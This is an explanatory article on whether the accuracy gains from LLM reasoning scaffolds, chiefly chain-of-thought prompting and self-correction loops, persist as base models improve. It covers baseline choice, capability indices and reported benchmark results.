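# Do the gains from LLM reasoning scaffolds persist as base models improve? The evidence and how to test it fairly

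## What a reasoning scaffold is, and what it means for its gain to persist

A large language model writes text one *token* (a short word or a fragment of a longer one) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, adds one of them to the text and repeats. A *reasoning scaffold* is something added around the model that changes how it answers questions without changing its weights. The same model often gets more questions right with a scaffold. The scaffold can be a single extra sentence in the prompt, a rule for choosing among several answers, or a program that runs the model in a loop with tools and a memory. The language model inside it is the *base model*.

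Base models improve every few months, while many of the best-known scaffolds date from 2022 and 2023. Researchers disagree about whether scaffolds that helped the models of that time still help current ones. One example is chain-of-thought prompting, which makes a model write out its working before it answers. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) compare two published claims about it. One is that it helps large models and hurts small ones. The other is that it most helps models that do not reason unprompted, which are often older or smaller.

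### One question, four answers

Ariel and colleagues asked Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model from Alibaba, a school math question: what number do you multiply 10 by to divide it by 2/3? The right answer is 3/2.

For a *direct answer*, the researchers began the model's reply with the opening of the answer box and stopped the model a few words later. The model used 12 tokens and answered 10 × 3/2, which is wrong because the question asks only for the multiplier. For *chain-of-thought*, they added the sentence "Let's think step by step", and the model wrote 218 tokens of working and ended with the correct answer, 3/2.

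The other two ways are hypothetical here, because the researchers did not run them on this question. One is a vote over five answers, a scaffold called *self-consistency*. Ariel and colleagues used *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most likely next token, so five runs would give five copies of the same text. A vote needs *sampling*, which draws each token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens come up. Suppose five sampled chains of thought end in 3/2, 15, 3/2, 3/2 and 2/3. One chain works out the quotient by mistake and another leaves the fraction unflipped, but the most common answer is still 3/2.

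The last way is to criticise and revise. The model drafts 10 × 3/2, a second call asks it to find faults in the draft, and a third asks for a new version that addresses the criticism. A good critique would point out that the answer should be the multiplier alone, but a bad one could lead the model to abandon a correct draft. The best-known scaffold of this kind is Self-Refine, which uses one model for the output, the feedback and the revision, without further training.

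The *baseline* here is the direct answer, which the same model gives on the same tasks without the scaffold. This baseline has two problems. Many models write out their working even when told not to, and the vote uses around a thousand tokens while the baseline uses 12, so a baseline with the same token budget may be preferable.

### Scaffolds and harnesses

When the base model has to act as well as answer, for instance by editing files or searching the web, the program around it is usually called a *harness*. There is no agreed distinction between "harness" and "scaffold". Hugging Face's glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), uses "scaffolding" for what the model works from (instructions, tool descriptions, answer format) and "harness" for the loop that calls the model, carries out its tool calls and decides when to stop. *Towards Portable Specification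 of the Agent Harness* (2026) considers a similar distinction, between what developers assemble beforehand and what runs, but rejects it because the running program keeps rebuilding the assembled part. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, treats the words as near-synonyms.

The simplest consistent usage is to let "scaffold" cover everything from one sentence to a large program, and to call an agent's scaffold a "harness". Scaffolds vary widely in size, even among coding agents. *Harness Engineering* contrasts mini-SWE-agent, whose scaffold is 100 lines of Python, with Claude Code, a commercial product with its own interface, permission system and plug-ins. An *evaluation harness* is a different thing, the system that hands out tasks and grades the results. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, developers who test an agent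 are testing the harness and the model together.

### The gain, and the shapes it can take

Let A(m, s) be the share of a fixed set of tasks that model m gets right inside scaffold s. The gain of the scaffold for that model is

G(m, s) = A(m, s) − A(m, baseline).

If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks on its own and 72 with the scaffold, the gain is 12 percentage points. Reports can also express the gain as a share of the errors the model made on its own, and the choice of unit can change the trend. The scaffold might have corrected 12 wrong answers and spoiled none, or corrected 20 and spoiled 8. If it spoils more answers than it corrects, the gain is negative. A gain means very little without its baseline, because it measures only the change from that baseline.

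To ask whether the gain persists is to ask how G(m, s) changes as one keeps s fixed and moves to more capable models. Here are the main possibilities, with invented gains in points:

| Pattern | Weak model | Middling model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Shrinking | 15 | 8 | 2 |
| Growing | 2 | 8 | 15 |
| Reversing | 10 | 2 | −5 |
| Rising, then falling | 2 | 12 | 3 |

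A reversal can also go the other way, with a scaffold hurting weak models but helping strong ones, as in the claim that chain-of-thought hurts small models. In the bottom row, someone who tested only the weak and strong models would see gains of 2 and 3 points and wrongly report a constant, negligible effect.

Gains from scaffolding in general could also persist even if gains from any particular scaffold do not. Each scaffold could lose its value within a year while the best one available at any time still added as much as before, because developers keep building new scaffolds for the tasks that new models still fail.

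A team choosing a system needs to know how a scaffold's gain changes as models improve. A scaffold uses tokens and time and needs maintenance, so if its gain is shrinking, the team should plan to remove it at a future model upgrade. Scaffolds also affect comparisons between models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. If every model gained equally from every scaffold, a ranking from any common scaffold would be reliable, but if gains differ between models, the ranking depends on the scaffold.

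The problem is most serious for evaluators who want to know what a model is able to do, perhaps because the ability is dangerous, since a better scaffold might have produced a higher score. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, notes that METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, treats its published figures as reasonable lower bounds for this reason. Such bounds would get closer to the truth as models improve if the gain from scaffolds shrinks, but would be most misleading for the strongest models if it grows.

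### Why the gain might shrink, and why it might grow

The argument that a scaffold's gain will shrink is that the scaffold supplies a procedure the model would otherwise skip, such as working before answering or checking a draft, and training can instil the same habit. Once the model has the habit, the scaffold only adds computation. *Agent Harness Design* (2026), written by an engineer at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives an example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up long tasks too early as it neared the limit on how much text it can take in at once, so the developers made the harness clear that text away. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer had the habit, and the resets had become "dead weight". In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), Rodionov hypothesises more generally that stronger models may increasingly build useful procedures for themselves, which would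 reduce the advantage of developer-supplied ones. Rodionov connects this with the computer scientist Richard Sutton's emphasis on general methods that exploit growing computation. Before collecting any data, Starace predicted a version of this, that accuracy would depend less on the choice of scaffold in frontier models than in mid-tier ones. Neither author's experiments straightforwardly confirmed the hypothesis.

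There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that training can absorb every scaffold. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) trains small models from scratch on nested parentheses and on Sokoban, a maze-like puzzle game. It wraps such a model in a harness, for example a backtracking algorithm, and then trains a student of the same size on the traces that model and harness produce together. If the student could match the model and harness together, the harness would be redundant. The paper then constructs a setting in which the student provably cannot do this, under standard assumptions about what the base model can compute. In that setting the gain would survive any amount of training on the harness's behaviour. The proof does not establish how many real tasks resemble that setting.

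The gains from scaffolds may grow as base models improve because scaffolds rely on the model's own abilities. Criticism helps only if the model can recognise an error, and a plan helps only if the model can draw up a sound one. Otherwise, the extra steps use more compute and add noise. In a small example, *AstroMind* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about spacecraft behaviour, tests a "Reasoning Loop" that makes the model break a problem down and check its own work. With the loop, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 improved in both reasoning quality and task outcomes, while Llama-3 improved less and unevenly. *AstroMind* suggests that the benefit scales with a model's existing capacity to track physical constraints, but results from three models are only weak evidence for this.

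Anthropic's article also contains an example on this side, involving compaction, in which the model summarises its earlier work so that it can continue past its context limit. On BrowseComp, a test of web searching, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however much compaction the developers allowed, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same setup. The higher scores alone don't show that the gain from compaction grew, because the newer models would presumably have scored higher without it too. The flat result for Sonnet 4.5 is better evidence of a growing gain, because allowing more compaction did not raise its score.

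Both expectations could be right at once. If a scaffold never spoils a correct answer, its gain is the baseline's *headroom* (the share of tasks it gets wrong) multiplied by the share of those wrong answers that the scaffold repairs. A weak model that gets 90% of tasks wrong and repairs 10% of those errors with the scaffold would gain 9 percentage points. A middling model that gets 50% wrong and repairs 40% of its errors would gain 20 points, and a strong model that gets 10% wrong and repairs 70% would gain 7. The strong model repairs the largest share of its errors but gains the least because it has so few to repair, so the gain rises and then falls across the three models.

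### What counts as a more capable model

Interpreting any of these patterns requires a way to order the models. Size, measured by the number of parameters (the values that make up a model's weights), is the easiest measure to look up but among the worst. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reports in *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) that GLM-5.2 scored 11 points higher on its Intelligence Index than GLM-5.1, which is exactly the same size. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, noted that this 27-billion-parameter model came within a point of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 on the same index, though DeepSeek's model has about sixty times as many parameters. If a scaffold did nothing for the Qwen model, plotting the result against size would give evidence that scaffolds need a large model, while plotting it against the index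 would give evidence that strong models no longer need the scaffold.

Release tier is the developer's own ranking of its products, such as Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. It is a tolerable measure of capability within one family at one date, but it can fail across dates. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* recounts how a new round of fine-tuning lifted DeepSeek's small Flash model past the company's larger Pro model. Starace tested whether dependence on the scaffold falls with capability by comparing Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Each higher tier was also a later version, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

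An index built from many benchmarks is better. The research group Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It borrows from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Following Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

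where C is the capability of the model, D the difficulty of the benchmark and α its slope, meaning how sharply scores climb around the point where C equals D. At that point the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI fits all three quantities together from benchmark results alone, with no information about size, release date or computing power, and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4, show what the slope does. A model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML, whose slope is 0.08, and 72% on ARC-AGI, whose slope is 0.21.

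A single number of this kind makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found that this is roughly true, with a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. But a model can still be strong overall and weak at the tasks used to test a scaffold. Conversely, Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field.

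Indices bring two further complications. First, the same weights may have several scores. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* page gives that model 20, 18, 16 or 10 on the current version of its index, depending on how much reasoning the user switches on. (Willison's figure of 52 comes from an earlier version, so it can't be compared with these.) A study of scaffolds has to fix the reasoning setting, or it will confuse a change of effort with a change of model. Second, the index may already include a scaffold. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, 15% of the Intelligence Index comes from office tasks that models carry out over as many as 500 turns in Stirrup, the firm's own harness. A model that happens to suit Stirrup will score higher, which is a problem when the index is used to test whether more capable models benefit from harnesses.

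The remaining option is to measure capability by accuracy on other tasks, which can be matched to the subject being tested. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, tested agents in eight scientific fields and wrote separate diagnostic questions for each field to estimate every model's knowledge and reasoning ability there. Capability and gain must be separated in some way, because if both are calculated from the same baseline run, a model that has an unlucky run will look weak and will also seem to benefit greatly from the scaffold. Chance alone can then make gains appear to fall as capability rises. Ariel and colleagues guarded against this by measuring capability and gain under different prompt templates, though on the same questions, and by repeating the analysis with the Epoch index.

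## Chain-of-thought prompting and the direct answer it is compared with

Chain-of-thought prompting is a good first test of whether a scaffold's gain persists, because the prompt can be as short as one sentence and researchers have tried it on models of very different sizes since 2022. Its gain is hard to measure, though, because the comparison requires answers that the model gave without reasoning, and many models reason in writing even when no one asks them to.

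### Why written steps help

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If a math problem takes six steps, each needing the result of the one before, a model that answers directly must do all six in the computation for a few tokens. With chain-of-thought prompting, it can write down each result and read it back when working out the next.

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested this account on three open-weight models: two Qwen-2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and a Llama-3.1 model with 8 billion. For direct answers to math problems, Kurtulush capped the reply at 32 or 64 tokens, which left little room for working. This is how the larger Qwen model did on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems:

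| Calculation steps in the problem | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 7.1% | 92.9% |

The last row is based on only 14 problems, but competition problems from the MATH benchmark showed the same pattern. Across the three models, chain-of-thought gained 54 to 68 points on the two math benchmarks. On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, which mostly test knowledge, it gained 0 to 4.6 points. Kurtulush points out that those knowledge questions may have been in the models' training data, so the small gains don't prove that the questions need no step-by-step computation.

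A chain of thought also uses far more computation than a capped answer, so Kurtulush's design cannot separate the value of the steps from the value of the extra tokens. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of extra tokens without content by prompting two large models to write a row of dots before answering. Accuracy was about the same as without the dots, and putting the reasoning after the answer did no better. In those models, at least, the benefit came from meaningful steps written before the answer.

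If the steps help because they hold intermediate results, chain-of-thought should help most on tasks that have such results. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in *To CoT or Not to CoT*. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 1,218 comparisons of chain-of-thought with direct answers in 110 papers. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as tracking the state of a coin through several flips), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy rose from 56.1% to 56.8%.

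A meta-analysis is limited to the prompts and models used in the papers it covers, so Sprague and colleagues also ran 14 models on 20 datasets and saw the same division. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions with an equals sign in their text or in the model's output. They then split math and logic problems into planning (such as turning the question into equations) and execution (solving them). Chain-of-thought mostly helped with execution, and giving the model's plan to a symbolic solver worked better still. So a conventional program can often replace chain-of-thought on the tasks where it helps most.

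### The 2022 evidence that only large models benefit

Wei and colleagues gave each model eight example questions with worked solutions, followed by the question to answer. The baseline examples gave only the answers. The researchers tested five families of models, from about 350 million parameters to the 540 billion of Google's largest PaLM model, and found that chain-of-thought helped only at around 100 billion parameters or more. On GSM8K it more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and scored lower than with direct answers. Gains were larger on harder problems and tiny or negative on one-step problems.

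Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the examples from the prompt. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write its reasoning, and then gave it back the question and reasoning with a cue such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The baseline put a similar cue straight after the question. They tested 17 models, from 0.3 to 540 billion parameters, and again the gain grew with model size. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 10.4% to 40.7% for OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and from 12.5% to 43.0% for PaLM. They found no gain on commonsense questions.

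Their results are also early evidence that the measured gain can depend heavily on the baseline. StrategyQA is a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. With a cue tailored to the answer format, text-davinci-002 scored 12.7% when answering directly and 54.8% with chain-of-thought, a gain of 42 points. With the plain cue "The answer is", it scored 54.3% directly and 52.3% with chain-of-thought, a loss of 2 points. Guessing would score far above 12.7% on yes-or-no questions, so the model must often have failed to give a usable yes or no with the tailored cue. The chain-of-thought scores were only 2.5 points apart, so nearly all of the difference between the two comparisons came from the baseline.

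### Requested and forced answers

Ariel and colleagues found that in 16 of 20 published comparisons between a direct answer and some other strategy, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in its "direct" answer. The math question from the previous section (what number do you multiply 10 by to divide it by 2/3?) shows how this can distort the comparison. When they told the Qwen model to give only the final answer, without any working, it still wrote 84 tokens of working and reached the correct answer, 3/2. When they began its reply for it and cut it short, it got the question wrong. Chain-of-thought therefore showed a gain on this question only against the second baseline.

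Ariel and colleagues call the first kind a *requested baseline* and the second a *forced baseline*. In the forced baseline, the evaluator writes the opening of the response and the model may add at most 16 tokens. They tested 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families, and switched off built-in reasoning in the models that had it. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 (a selection of competition problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of logic and language tasks). Each model answered under 24 randomly drawn prompt templates, so that no single wording could decide the result.

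They then measured *w*, the share of a model's requested answers that were longer than 16 tokens. Averaged over models, *w* was 43% on both math benchmarks and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K it ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others. Long answers don't always contain reasoning, so they had a language model check 2,525 of the requested answers for a step towards the answer. At most 1% of the short answers contained one, compared with 63% of the long ones on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. So *w* is an upper bound on how often a model reasons. Models also wrote long answers more often on harder questions, where reasoning helps most.

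How often a model reasons depends on how the evaluator words the request. On GSM8K, the reasoning rate w was 100% with no instruction about working, and still 33% with an instruction not to show any working "under any circumstances". Forced accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% under all six wordings.

*Thinking Inertia* (2026) also reports that DeepSeek-V4-Flash reasoned visibly in 99.9% of its answers to open-ended questions, even with its thinking mode disabled. Models did this least on yes-or-no questions, more on multiple choice and most on open-ended questions. Strict instructions to give only the answer suppressed some of the reasoning, but they also lowered accuracy on open-ended tasks by about 15 points on average. Stricter instructions can therefore make chain-of-thought look more valuable by lowering the accuracy of the direct answers it is compared with.

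### A gain of 2.7 points or 16.0

The clearest case is Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship, which Ariel and colleagues ran with its reasoning mode off. It was the most accurate model they tested on both math benchmarks. On 398 MATH-500 questions, chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy by 2.7 points over the requested baseline (95% interval 1.5 to 3.9), in which the model was asked for the answer alone but answered at length 79% of the time. The gain over the forced baseline was 16.0 points (12.5 to 19.5).

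A short calculation shows how much of the gap those long answers explain. Let C be a model's accuracy with chain-of-thought and F its forced accuracy. Suppose its long requested answers do as well as chain-of-thought and its short ones do as well as forced answers. Its requested accuracy is then wC + (1 − w)F, and its gain over the requested baseline is

C − [wC + (1 − w)F] = (1 − w)(C − F).

In other words, multiplying the forced gain by 1 − w should give the requested gain. For Qwen4-Max that is 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. Here is the same calculation for that model and four others cases, from the accuracies that Ariel and colleagues report:

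| Model and benchmark | w | Forced gain | Predicted requested gain | Measured requested gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen4-Max, MATH-500 | 79% | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Qwen4-Max, BIG-Bench Hard | 39% | 16.2 | 9.9 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, GSM8K | 41% | 60.6 | 35.5 | 38.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, MATH-500 | 39% | 40.4 | 24.8 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, GSM8K | 0.3% | 45.8 | 45.7 | 56.8 |

The prediction is close in the first four rows but misses by 11 points in the last. Qwen3.5-122B almost never wrote a long answer, but its short requested answers were right 40.2% of the time, against 51.2% for its forced answers. Beginning the reply for this model seems to have helped it for some reason other than reasoning, and w can't correct for that. Supplying the opening is a small intervention, so the forced baseline isn't neutral either.

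The correction fails more thoroughly on HotpotQA, a benchmark that Ariel and colleagues held back until they had finished the other analyses. Its questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, and many answers are long names. Only 20% of the requested answers over 16 tokens contained a reasoning step, so length was no longer a sign of reasoning. Chain-of-thought also added very little there, with a median gain of 0.7 points, so the order of the models depended on small differences between their baselines. The forced gain ordered 84 of the 406 pairs of models differently from the requested gain, and the corrected gain ordered 88 differently, so the correction slightly increased the disagreement. On MATH-500, the correction had cut the number of such pairs from 84 to 24.

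### Do stronger models gain more?

The choice of baseline matters for persistence because models differ widely in how much they reason unprompted. Ariel and colleagues compared every pair of models to see which gained more from chain-of-thought. Switching the baseline reversed the result for about one pair in five (21% on MATH-500, 20% on GSM8K and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard). Changing the prompt template while keeping the baseline reversed it for only 4% to 8% of pairs.

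They then fitted a line through the models' gains, plotted against each model's accuracy in the baseline, to see whether gain rises with capability. The slopes below are in points of gain per point of accuracy, with 95% intervals:

| Benchmark | Requested baseline | Forced baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −0.32 (−0.68 to 0.21) | 0.34 (−0.25 to 1.07) |
| MATH-500 | 0.03 (−0.30 to 0.64) | 1.07 (0.62 to 1.59) |
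| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.33 (0.20 to 0.44) | 0.82 (0.57 to 1.10) |

On MATH-500, a model whose direct answers are 10 points more accurate gains about 11 points more from chain-of-thought when measured against the forced baseline, but the gain is almost unchanged when measured against the requested one. Evaluators testing the same models on the same questions could therefore report either a growing or a constant gain, depending on their baseline. On GSM8K, the slopes of gain against direct-answer accuracy have opposite signs under the two baselines, though neither is clearly different from zero on its own.

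Baseline accuracy is a problematic measure of capability, for the reason given earlier. When Ariel and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index instead, gains rose with capability under both baselines on all three benchmarks. The rise was again less steep under the requested baseline, but the difference was large enough to rule out chance only on BIG-Bench Hard. Within this panel of models, the evidence therefore better supports gains that grow with capability. The flat or falling gains seem to depend partly on both the baseline and the choice of horizontal axis.

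Direct tests of model size only moderately support the 2022 claim that larger models gain more from chain-of-thought. Ariel and colleagues examined eight series of models, each differing only in size within one family and generation. On MATH-500, gain rose with size in seven of the eight series under the requested baseline and in four under the forced one. On BIG-Bench Hard, it rose in six under the requested baseline and in all eight under the forced one. The companion claim, that chain-of-thought hurts small models, rarely held. On each benchmark, the smallest model lost accuracy in at most three of the eight series. Unlike most models in the 2022 experiments, these are all instruction-tuned, and their developers have probably trained them on a great deal of worked reasoning.

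The competing claim is that chain-of-thought helps models less if they already reason unprompted. It rests on requested baselines, where it is close to true by construction. A model with w near 100% already reasons in nearly every "direct" answer, so an instruction to reason can't add much, however much the model depends on reasoning. The claim is useful to a user deciding whether to add the instruction, but it is misleading as evidence that strong models no longer need step-by-step working, because Qwen4-Max loses 16 points on MATH-500 when it has to answer without it.

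Still, 16 points is small compared with the panel's median gain of 43.6 points on MATH-500 over the forced baseline. On GSM8K, Qwen4-Max gained 6.1 points against a median of 58.9. It gained so little because its forced answers, all within 16 tokens, were already right on 90.2% of GSM8K questions and 83.9% of a 100-question sample from MATH-500. Reasoning could therefore have added at most about 10 points on GSM8K. The six larger open-weight models that Ariel and colleagues added, of up to 675 billion parameters, mostly fell within the panel's range. One flagship is too little to establish a trend, but these figures fit the rising-then-falling pattern described earlier, with the strongest models able to solve many of these problems without writing out their reasoning.

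Neither baseline suits every purpose. A team that will deploy its models with a request for the final answer should measure gains against that request. Ariel and colleagues simulated a team that could use chain-of-thought on only a third of its models. If the team chose those models by their gains over forced answers and then deployed with requests, it lost 13.1 points per chosen model on MATH-500 compared with choosing by gains over requested answers. If it chose by gains over requested answers and then deployed with forced answers, it lost 2 to 3 points on the three main benchmarks.

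The same problem affects other prompts. Showing a model five example questions with only their answers lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5.7 points with the requested baseline but raised it by 2.9 points with the forced one. The examples cut w from 43.7% to 4.0%, so their main effect in the requested condition was to stop the models from reasoning.

### The trend differs by task

Sprague and colleagues found that the gain differs between symbolic and other tasks, and this difference holds when the baseline changes. On BIG-Bench Hard, Ariel and colleagues measured a gain 14.5 points larger on symbolic tasks than on language tasks under the requested baseline, and 18.2 points larger under the forced one. The relationship between the gain and model capability is less consistent.

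In Kurtulush's experiment, the gain from chain-of-thought on GSM8K fell from 68.0 points with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 53.9 with the 32-billion one. The small model already scored 91.1% with chain-of-thought, which left little room for improvement, while direct accuracy rose from 23.1% to 39.9%. On HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, chain-of-thought lowered the small model's accuracy by 28.7 points but raised the large one's by 23.2. This reversal is somewhat suspect because HumanEval has only 164 problems and the small model beat the large one at writing code directly, 74.4% to 62.2%. Direct answers could also run to 256 tokens on HumanEval, because 32 are too few for a function.

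A larger study of code generation gives a different picture. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, ran six models on six sets of Python problems. They compared direct generation with "Let's think step by step", and also with reasoning that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had written for the problem in advance. The gains here are averages over the six sets, in points:

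| Model | Direct accuracy | Gain from "step by step" | Gain from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 44.7% | −1.1 | +8.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 46.5% | −0.7 | +11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 56.8% | −1.7 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 56.9% | −4.6 | +2.4 |
| GPT-5 | 59.8% | −0.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 60.0% | −5.8 | −0.1 |

The models' own step-by-step reasoning hurt all six of them, and the harm had no clear relation to capability. Reasoning first probably doesn't help because a program is already a sequence of written steps, so writing the direct answer gives a model plenty of room to compute. Jin and colleagues attribute the harm to plausible but faulty reasoning that leads to wrong code.

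The last column looks like a textbook case of a shrinking gain, and Jin and colleagues read it that way, concluding that larger models have internalised the reasoning. But the scaffold brings in a second model. A 7-billion-parameter model that follows DeepSeek-R1's reasoning borrows some of DeepSeek-R1's ability, and a model that is as good as DeepSeek-R1 has nothing to borrow. The quality of the borrowed reasoning mattered a great deal. In a further test across 12 programming languages, structured plans by GPT-5-Mini raised average accuracy from 71.9% to 76.7%, while plans in the same format by a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model lowered it to 69.2%. (Rule-heavy prompts raise a separate problem, since a set of rules that helps one model can hurt the next.)

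The effect of chain-of-thought varies even more on tasks that ask for an explanation. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with and without chain-of-thought on 21 datasets that ask for the best explanation of some evidence. Small models gained most where the explanation follows from chaining premises. On the dataset NeuLR, Qwen-3.5-4B rose from 13.3% to 68.0% and Gemma-4-31B from 54.0% to 70.7%, while Gemini-3.8-Flash fell from 68.7% to 66.0%. On tasks that ask for an open-ended hypothesis, chain-of-thought often lowered scores, and not only those of weak models. GPT-5.6-Luna fell from 76.7% to 64.7% on a dataset about scientific mechanisms, and Qwen-3.5-2B fell from 34.7% to 18.7% on one about unusual everyday events.

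Each of these scores rests on 50 questions with three samples each, so a difference of a few points means little. The models were also merely asked to answer directly, so the shrinking gain on NeuLR could come partly from stronger models reasoning in their direct answers, as Qwen4-Max did. Salimi and colleagues themselves decline to treat the absence of a written trace as evidence that a model did no reasoning.

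### When built-in reasoning stays on

Developers have trained many recent models to write a long chain of thought before replying, without a prompt asking for it. Ariel and colleagues tested eight open-weight models that let the user switch this built-in reasoning on and off, seven of them from Qwen. Five of the eight nearly always finished their reasoning within the 30,720-token limit. Four of these, all from the Qwen3 generation, scored 8 to 10 points higher on MATH-500 with built-in reasoning than with the step-by-step prompt, and the fifth scored about the same either way.

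The other three ran into the limit on 21% to 42% of questions, and an unfinished answer counted as wrong, so built-in reasoning looked worse than the one-sentence prompt. With a limit that low, the results reflect the token budget as much as the reasoning. Replacing one baseline with the other also changed the order of 11 of the 28 possible pairs of models on GSM8K.

Ariel and colleagues note that the flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. This removes the natural control condition. An evaluator can still compare a request for the answer alone with a request that includes a step-by-step instruction. This comparison measures what the instruction adds to the built-in reasoning, which is what a user of that model needs to know. It doesn't measure how much the built-in reasoning itself helps, so a gain near zero would not mean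 that the model could do without it.

Starting the reply for the model requires an interface that allows it, and may come too late, because a model can do its built-in reasoning before the visible reply begins. For the same reason, w is no longer a reliable guide if the evaluator counts only visible tokens, since a short visible answer may follow thousands of hidden tokens. Billing records can help show whether a model used hidden reasoning. Ariel and colleagues checked that Alibaba had charged for no reasoning tokens before concluding that Qwen4-Max had answered with reasoning mode off.

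Comparing models also becomes harder. In part of their experiment, Salimi and colleagues disabled built-in reasoning for seven models, but had to leave Gemini-3.8-Flash on its minimal setting because its reasoning can't be turned off completely. Gemini had the best score on four of the seven tests in that part, and we can't tell from the scores how much of its lead came from the reasoning it kept.

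In such a model, an evaluator can still measure the effect of more reasoning, but not the effect of reasoning compared with none. If the developer offers several effort settings, the evaluator can run the same questions at each and see how accuracy rises with the number of tokens the model uses. If one flagship gains 3 points between its lowest and highest settings and its successor gains 1, the newer model benefits less from additional reasoning. However, the two models may do different amounts of reasoning at their lowest settings, so the evaluator also has to report how many reasoning tokens each used at that setting.

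## Reflection and self-correction

Chain-of-thought prompting gives a model one pass at a problem, and a reflection scaffold adds at least one more. The usual version is the sequence of draft, critique and revision described earlier. Some skip the critique and just ask the model to reconsider. Others repeat the loop for a fixed number of rounds or until the draft passes a check. Whether the loop helps depends heavily on who or what does the checking.

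### Outside feedback and the model's own judgement

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop that can use outside feedback. The model attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and the model writes a short account of what went wrong, which stays in the prompt for the next attempt. For programming tasks, the evaluator runs the code against up to six unit tests (small checks on known inputs) that the model wrote. With GPT-4, the loop raised accuracy on HumanEval from 80% to 91%, but lowered it from 80% to 77% on MBPP, another set of Python problems. The model's tests were less reliable on MBPP, where 16% of the programs that passed them were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

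GPT-4 solved 60% of 50 hard Rust programming problems alone and 68% with the full loop. With the tests removed from the loop, it solved only 52%, because it could not tell which programs already worked and made harmful edits to them.

Shinn and colleagues expected Reflexion to improve as models did, but their results are mixed. The weak open model starchat-beta gained nothing on HumanEval. However, on 100 HotpotQA questions with the relevant passages supplied, the gain fell from 17 points for the older text-davinci-003 to 14 for GPT-3.5 and 12 for GPT-4.

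The HotpotQA loop also had an advantage that no real user has, because after each attempt the program told the model whether its answer matched the correct one. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how much such help matters. When the answer key determined when to stop revising, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K and GPT-4 from 95.5% to 97.5%. When the models had to judge their own answers, two rounds of revision lowered GPT-3.5 to 74.7% and GPT-4 to 89.0%. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 41.8%, perhaps because the request for a review pushed it towards another plausible option.

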